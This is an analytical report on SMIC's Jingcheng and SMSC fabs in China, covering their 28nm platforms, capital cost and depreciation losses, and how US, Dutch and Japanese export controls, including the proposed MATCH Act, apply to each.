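
| 28nm platform | Status at end of 2025 | Status in mid-2026 | Intended uses |
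|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-low leakage | Design kit released, validation under way in several types of product | Mass production "at a certain scale" | Phones, televisions, set-top boxes, image processing, connected devices |
| Embedded flash | Full process flow established, basic memory cells working | Process optimised, design kit still in preparation | Central controllers and driver-assistance systems in cars |

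A low-leakage transistor wastes little current when switched off, which matters most in battery-powered devices. Embedded flash, which is memory on the same chip as the processor, keeps a car controller's software when the power is off. A design kit contains the rules and models that customers need to design a chip for a process. Without a finished kit, the embedded-flash platform is unlikely to reach volume production soon.

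SMIC does not say which fabs run either platform. Jingcheng's planned processes would suit both, but SMIC was already selling 14nm chips in 2019 and has other fabs that can make 28nm chips.

The market may also become crowded. SMIC has planned mature-node fabs in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Tianjin as well, and its competitors are expanding too. Li reported in *Nexchip Semiconductor launches US$5.1bn Hefei fab to scale 28nm mature-node capacity* that Nexchip, another Chinese foundry, had begun an RMB 35.5 billion expansion. SMIC warned in its annual report of possible "structural oversupply", although in 2026 it was still raising prices for products in short supply.

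### Investment per wafer

A fab's planned cost divided by its planned monthly output is a rough measure of how much capital its process needs. SMIC's 2018 plan for SMSC was for an investment of about $10.2 billion and an output of 35,000 wafers a month.

| Fab | Planned investment | Planned wafers per month | Investment per monthly wafer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jingcheng, phase one | $7.6bn | 100,000 | $76,000 |
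| SMIC's Tianjin fab | $7.5bn | 100,000 | $75,000 |
| SMSC | $10.2bn | 35,000 | about $290,000 |

Judging by the Tianjin figure, Jingcheng's budget was normal for a SMIC fab at 28nm and older. SMSC's was almost four times as high, mainly because multiple patterning adds steps, which take more machine time. If each wafer needs twice as many hours on etching machines, the fab must buy twice as many of them to finish the same number of wafers.

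Advanced lines also need more precise machines and more inspection. Scale explains some of the difference too, because Jingcheng can spread the cost of its cleanroom, power supply and water treatment over almost three times as many wafers as SMSC.

These figures are budgets, not final costs. SMIC drew up SMSC's budget when 14nm was its next process generation. The N+2 and N+3 lines need more patterning, so they have probably cost more per wafer than budgeted.

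### Why a new fab loses money at first

SMIC starts to depreciate a machine as soon as it is ready for use. It depreciates machinery in equal annual amounts over five to ten years, and buildings over 25 years.

Orders take longer to build up. SMIC first makes a small trial batch of a customer's design, which the customer packages and tests. If the chips meet the requirements, "risk production" follows, in which SMIC improves the yield and expands capacity. Customers place full orders only after that. Running a fab half-empty saves little money, because direct materials and labour made up less than 8% of SMIC's cost of sales in 2025.

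The effect on Jingcheng can be illustrated by treating its whole $7.6 billion budget as machinery, all installed at once:

| Share of capacity in use | Depreciation per wafer over ten years | Depreciation per wafer over five years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | $633 | $1,267 |
| 50% | $1,267 | $2,533 |
| 25% | $2,533 | $5,067 |

SMIC's average selling price in 2025 was $907 per 8-inch equivalent, or about $2,040 for a 12-inch wafer. When the fab is full, depreciation per wafer is between a third and two thirds of that price. At a quarter of capacity, it exceeds the price. Installing machines in stages makes the early losses smaller than in this example but does not eliminate them.

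Jingcheng started up during a slump. SMIC (2023) reported that group revenue fell 15% between the third and fourth quarters of 2022. In 2023, the group's depreciation and amortisation rose 17% while shipments fell 17%, so the charge per 8-inch-equivalent wafer rose from $320 to $455. Gross margin fell from 38% to 19.3%. By 2025, higher shipments had reduced the charge to $393, and the margin had recovered slightly to 21%.

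SMIC will have more depreciation to record. At the end of 2025, it had not yet begun to depreciate its unfinished buildings and equipment, which were on its books at $13.2 billion, about 40% of the value of all its property and equipment. In the first half of 2026, depreciation and amortisation were already 32% higher than a year earlier.

### Jingcheng's share of the losses

SMIC does not publish Jingcheng's own results. Its annual report combines them with those of SMSC, SMNC, SMIC Shenzhen and SMOC, which owns a newer fab in Shanghai. The other companies' figures still allow a rough estimate of the losses at the newer fabs.

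The four companies other than SMSC lost roughly $250 million combined in 2024. One of them, SMNC, made a profit of RMB 1.7 billion (roughly $240 million), according to Yicai, so the other three, Jingcheng, SMIC Shenzhen and SMOC, must have lost about $500 million combined.

The same calculation, applied to SMIC's portion of the profits, puts its share of the three companies' loss at about 56%. At the end of 2025, SMIC owned 54% of Jingcheng, 55% of SMIC Shenzhen and 70% of SMOC. If SMOC had lost most of the money, SMIC's share of the loss would have been nearer 70%, so Jingcheng and Shenzhen probably lost most of it. The figures don't show how much each of those two lost.

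SMNC's net profit rose from 5% of revenue in 2023 to 13% in 2024 and 17% in the first eight months of 2025. The company dates from 2013, so its earliest machines have passed SMIC's ten-year limit for depreciation. Jingcheng's profit margin could rise in the same way if the fab stays full and prices hold up, but most of its machines will not reach that limit until the 2030s.

### Claims of advanced production

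The evidence for advanced production at Jingcheng is weak. SemiAnalysis came closest to a credible claim in April 2025, when it said SMIC was adding advanced capacity in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Jingcheng is a plausible site because it is SMIC's newest fab company in Beijing, but SMIC Beijing and SMNC also operate in the city.

In the 2020 announcement, "28nm and above" probably means 28nm and larger nodes. Chipmakers in China commonly use the phrase that way, and Zhang's account of the announcement describes the products as mature. Clarke had earlier suggested that it probably meant 28nm and finer, but noted that the documents were unclear.

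Jingcheng's budget also suggests that SMIC did not plan an advanced line for the first phase. At SMSC's planned cost per wafer of monthly capacity, a line for 10,000 wafers a month would cost $2.9 billion, more than a third of the first phase's budget. SMIC would have had to raise more capital or give up much of the planned 28nm capacity. It could still convert part of the fab later, because some of the DUV machines that print 28nm layers can also print finer ones with multiple patterning.

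## Equipment and US export controls at the two fabs

SMSC and Jingcheng need the same main types of machine, though SMSC needs more of them for each wafer. The leading suppliers are in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments all restrict exports to China. The US rules are much stricter for SMSC than for Jingcheng.

### Who makes the machines

| Type of machine | What it does | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
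|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | SMEE |
| Etching | Removes material to follow the pattern | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, Naura |
| Deposition | Adds thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International (Netherlands) | Naura, Piotech |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks dimensions | KLA and Applied Materials (US), Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | Skyverse, Shanghai Jingce |

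China's largest gap in chipmaking equipment is in lithography. SMIC's 7nm lines widely use two types of foreign immersion machines, ASML's NXT:2000i class and Nikon's NSR-S631E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. China has no equivalent for volume manufacturing, and nobody has confirmed that any fab uses SMEE's SSA/800-10W machine in production.

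Chinese toolmakers are stronger in etching and deposition. SMIC also needs more of these machines because it relies on multiple patterning. Little public evidence shows whose machines it uses for these steps. In its interim report, SMIC mentions the "introduction and cultivation of new suppliers" as a way to make its supply chain safer.

US officials believe toolmakers and fabs in China are working closely together. In *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security accused seven Chinese companies of developing lithography technology with advanced fabs, which it did not name.

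The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports of US-controlled goods need a licence. A 2024 rule added Naura, Piotech, Skyverse and Shanghai Jingce, so the controls now affect Chinese machines as well as foreign ones. A Chinese etching machine may contain American valves, sensors or chips, and supplying these to a listed maker requires a licence that the department will normally refuse. AMEC was not added, but it lost a status that had let it buy certain US goods without individual licences.

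### Parts and service

Installed machines can keep running under a ban on new sales, but they still need spare parts, software updates and engineers who know how to adjust them. A lithography machine that runs for 80% of the day instead of 90% prints about 11% fewer wafers. Poor adjustment can also reduce yield, especially on SMSC's multiple-patterned layers.

Independent service companies may be unable to fully replace the original maker's software and process settings, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. SMIC lists shortages of new equipment, parts and "service supports" among the risks to its business.

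US rules already restrict spare parts for listed companies, because the licence requirement covers all goods subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Those goods include American goods anywhere in the world and some foreign goods made with American technology or components. The department has also restricted know-how that would raise the hourly output of certain lithography machines by more than 1%.

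### The US rules from 2020 to 2026

The Commerce Department put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List on 18 December 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cites evidence of dealings between SMIC and Chinese military companies. Exporters needed a licence to supply the listed companies with anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations. The department would normally refuse licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including EUV technology, and would judge other applications case by case.

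That test was narrow because many machines that can make 7nm chips can also make 28nm chips, so they are not uniquely required for 7nm. A Commerce official called the limit a "forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). The official said SMIC was mainly making older chips and would "certainly" need a US tool to reach production at 10nm and below.

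Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to get a licence for any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if they know it will help make chips at a Chinese facility that produces "advanced-node" chips. For logic chips, that means a process of 16nm or 14nm and below, or any process with non-planar transistors such as FinFETs. The rule applies whether or not the fab's owner is on the Entity List.

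A package of rules in December 2024 gave 16 companies a label called Footnote 5. They include SMSC, SMIC, SMIC Beijing, SMNC and a SMIC research company in Shanghai. For these 16 companies, the licence requirement extends to specified chipmaking equipment made outside the United States with American technology or components, so an American toolmaker cannot avoid it by building a machine in Malaysia. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes the rules' aim as disrupting Huawei's emerging network of Chinese suppliers.

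The department also now normally refuses all licence applications for SMSC, including those for equipment that only older processes need. For SMIC itself, it still considers items for 8-inch production case by case. SMIC's listed companies in Shenzhen and Tianjin did not receive Footnote 5 and have somewhat more room for exceptions. The department treats SMNC as strictly as SMSC, even though SMNC is an older fab company, so the listings do not simply divide SMIC's advanced fabs from its mature ones.

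The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. This affects SMSC indirectly, by limiting how many AI chips Huawei can finish.

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the restrictions on several of its lists to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. Direct, indirect and combined holdings all count (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The United States suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it by two months. Unless the department acts again, the rule takes effect on 10 January 2027.

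### Dutch and Japanese licences

The Footnote 5 requirement does not apply to exports from countries whose own controls the United States considers adequate, including the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore largely decide what ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron may ship from their home countries.

The Netherlands has required an export licence for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines since September 2023, and for two older immersion models since September 2024. SMIC probably bought most of its NXT:2000i-class machines before licences became hard to get. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023.

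A licence requirement is not a ban. ASML still sells DUV immersion machines in China, as The Next Web reported in 2026.

### How the rules apply to each fab

| US measure | SMSC | Jingcheng | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List, December 2020 | Named | Not named | In force, stricter since 2024 |
| Advanced-fab rule, October 2022 | Applies | Does not apply to a fab making only 28nm and older | In force |
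| Footnote 5, December 2024 | Named | Not named | In force |
| 50% ownership rule, September 2025 | No change, since SMSC is already named | Would apply | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| MATCH Act, April 2026 | Would apply | Would apply | Bill, not law |

SMIC founded Jingcheng on 7 December 2020, eleven days before the first listing. It was not among the eleven companies in that listing, and the December 2024 rule did not add it. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), while the ownership rule is suspended, the Entity List covers only the listed companies and units that are not legally distinct from them, such as branches. Jingcheng is a separate company with its own shareholders, so SMIC's listing does not automatically extend to it.

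If the ownership rule returns, it will cover Jingcheng, because SMIC owns 51% of it under the founding agreement and 54% by SMIC's own latest figure. Jingcheng would then face the same restrictions as SMIC, which is on the list, even for 28nm equipment. SMIC also controls SMSC, but its 41.6% stake is below the threshold, which shows how crude the ownership test is. The lower stake makes no difference while SMSC is on the list by name.

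For now, Jingcheng can buy much of what a 28nm fab needs. Suppliers can generally sell it ordinary American etching, deposition and inspection machines without a licence, unless SMIC or another listed company is a party to the sale or the supplier knows that the fab makes advanced chips. The most capable American machines require a licence for any buyer in China. Jingcheng can also buy Dutch or Japanese immersion machines if the exporting government grants any required licence.

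Equipment that suppliers can legally export to a fab may still arrive late or not at all. If Yuan is right to link Jingcheng's 2023 delay to the export controls, the controls can slow even a mature-node fab that they do not formally target. Suppliers may avoid a SMIC subsidiary rather than risk breaking the rules by mistake, or may wait for legal advice before they ship.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would remove most of the difference in US export controls between the two fabs. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House in April 2026, and senators from both parties followed with a companion bill. The act's text names SMIC, Huawei and the toolmakers AMEC, Naura and Piotech.

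A bill introduced by Rep. Baumgartner would restrict exports, servicing and technical support to every fab run by SMIC and four other Chinese companies, including subsidiaries and affiliates, according to his office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. It would also ban the sale of DUV immersion machines to any buyer in China. The original version would have banned cryogenic etching machines too, but an amendment removed that ban.

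The bill covers whole companies rather than individual fabs because its supporters worry that tools licensed for mature production may be used on advanced lines.

The ban on immersion machines would affect Jingcheng directly, because its finest 28nm layers need them. Jingcheng could keep using the machines it has, but it would lose foreign servicing and could not buy more for a second phase. SMSC would lose less access to American goods, since the department already refuses almost everything. Its main new problem would be maintaining its Dutch and Japanese machines.

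The MATCH Act's controls depend on US allies, which would have 150 days to adopt similar restrictions or face unilateral US measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this alignment the most important part of the bill and notes that no later administration could reverse the controls on its own. The Commerce Department's rules are easier to undo. Its ownership rule, for example, was suspended in a trade deal.

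The MATCH Act would become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, lawmakers moved to add three China-related export-control measures to the defence bill, and Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The MATCH Act was probably one of the three. The full House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

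On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip measures to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval that three chip-export bills needed to be included, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Their main provision would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of AI chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell. It will not be clear whether the defense bill includes the MATCH Act's equipment controls until congressional leaders release the final text, which they were expected to do within days.

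### The Applied Materials case

In February 2026, Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary settled the largest known enforcement case over SMIC. They agreed to pay about $252 million for 56 unlicensed shipments of equipment to SMIC, worth about $126 million. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum, and the second-highest in the history of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The company must also carry out two internal audits of its export compliance.

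Applied Materials (2026) says the shipments took place between November 2020 and July 2022 and attributes them to a misunderstanding of which regulations applied. The Commerce Department treated them as "reexports", meaning shipments of US-controlled goods from one foreign country to another. In *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), Arnold & Porter interprets the case as a sign that the department is watching how suppliers route their goods.

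The $126 million covers only the unlicensed shipments, so it does not measure SMIC's total purchases from Applied Materials. It is much less than the $8.2 billion of buildings and equipment that SMIC added in 2025, but even a few missing machines can delay a much larger investment.

### Do the controls hold SMIC back?

SMIC crossed the 2020 "redline" quickly and was probably shipping its 7nm-class mining chip by mid-2021, about half a year after the listing. The Commerce official may still have been right that SMIC needed American tools, because SMIC already owned many, the 2020 rule allowed case-by-case approval for most others, and Applied Materials was still shipping equipment without licences in 2022. The early 7nm chips are evidence that the first controls were narrow and had gaps, but they do not show that SMIC could have managed without foreign machines.

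The argument that the controls limit SMIC rests mainly on its lack of EUV. Without EUV, SMIC's newest process remains well behind TSMC's in density. According to ChinaTechNews, SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng argues that computing performance matters more than the process name, and says China's own logic chips are at the 7nm and 5nm level. But SMIC needs more steps to make each such chip than a foundry with EUV would.

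The controls' effect on yield is harder to estimate. Thirty extra steps that each ruin 0.5% of the chips would cut a 50% yield to 43%. At 2% a step, the yield would fall to 27%. SMIC does not publish its losses per step, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a low yield comes from extra patterning and how much from inexperience or large chips.

The controls have not set a fixed limit on output. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by more than 75% between the end of 2025 and 2027, although Nikkei's sources put current output much lower than they do. To grow that much, SMIC would need to keep getting foreign lithography machines, which it cannot yet replace with Chinese ones.

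The opposite view is that the controls have helped SMIC by giving it customers who cannot go elsewhere. SMIC's revenue rose 24% to $5.5 billion in the first half of 2026, and its profit more than doubled to $677 million. Even SMSC, which is under the strictest controls, made a profit in 2024.

Other causes explain much of these results. SMIC describes a worldwide surge in demand for AI chips and memory, which would have lifted its sales anyway. Its profit also included large one-off gains, mostly from investments held by companies it has stakes in. Excluding one-off items, profit rose 63%.

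SMIC's captive market comes from US limits on foundry access and chip sales, not from the restrictions on equipment. Huawei depends on SMIC because US rules keep it from using TSMC, and Chinese AI companies buy domestic chips partly because they cannot freely buy Nvidia's. The United States could keep those rules while letting SMIC buy more machines, or lift them while still restricting its equipment. Faisal notes that Washington still allows Nvidia's older H200 chips into China case by case, so the market is not completely captive. A ban on Blackwell-class chips would strengthen demand for Huawei's processors, and so for SMIC's advanced wafers.

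The controls have probably helped Chinese toolmakers more than they have helped SMIC. A bad machine can spoil wafers worth thousands of dollars each, so a fab has little reason to try an unproven Chinese one while it can freely buy foreign machines. The risk of losing its foreign supplier gives it a strong reason to try the Chinese machine and help fix its faults. The US government evidently took the toolmakers' progress seriously enough to add much of the Chinese equipment industry to its Entity List in 2024.

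Progress in etching or deposition does not solve the lithography problem. A fab can replace its foreign etching machines a few at a time and keep the rest running while it tests the new ones. But without a working immersion machine, SMSC could not print its 7nm-class layers, and Jingcheng could not print the finest layers of its 28nm chips.
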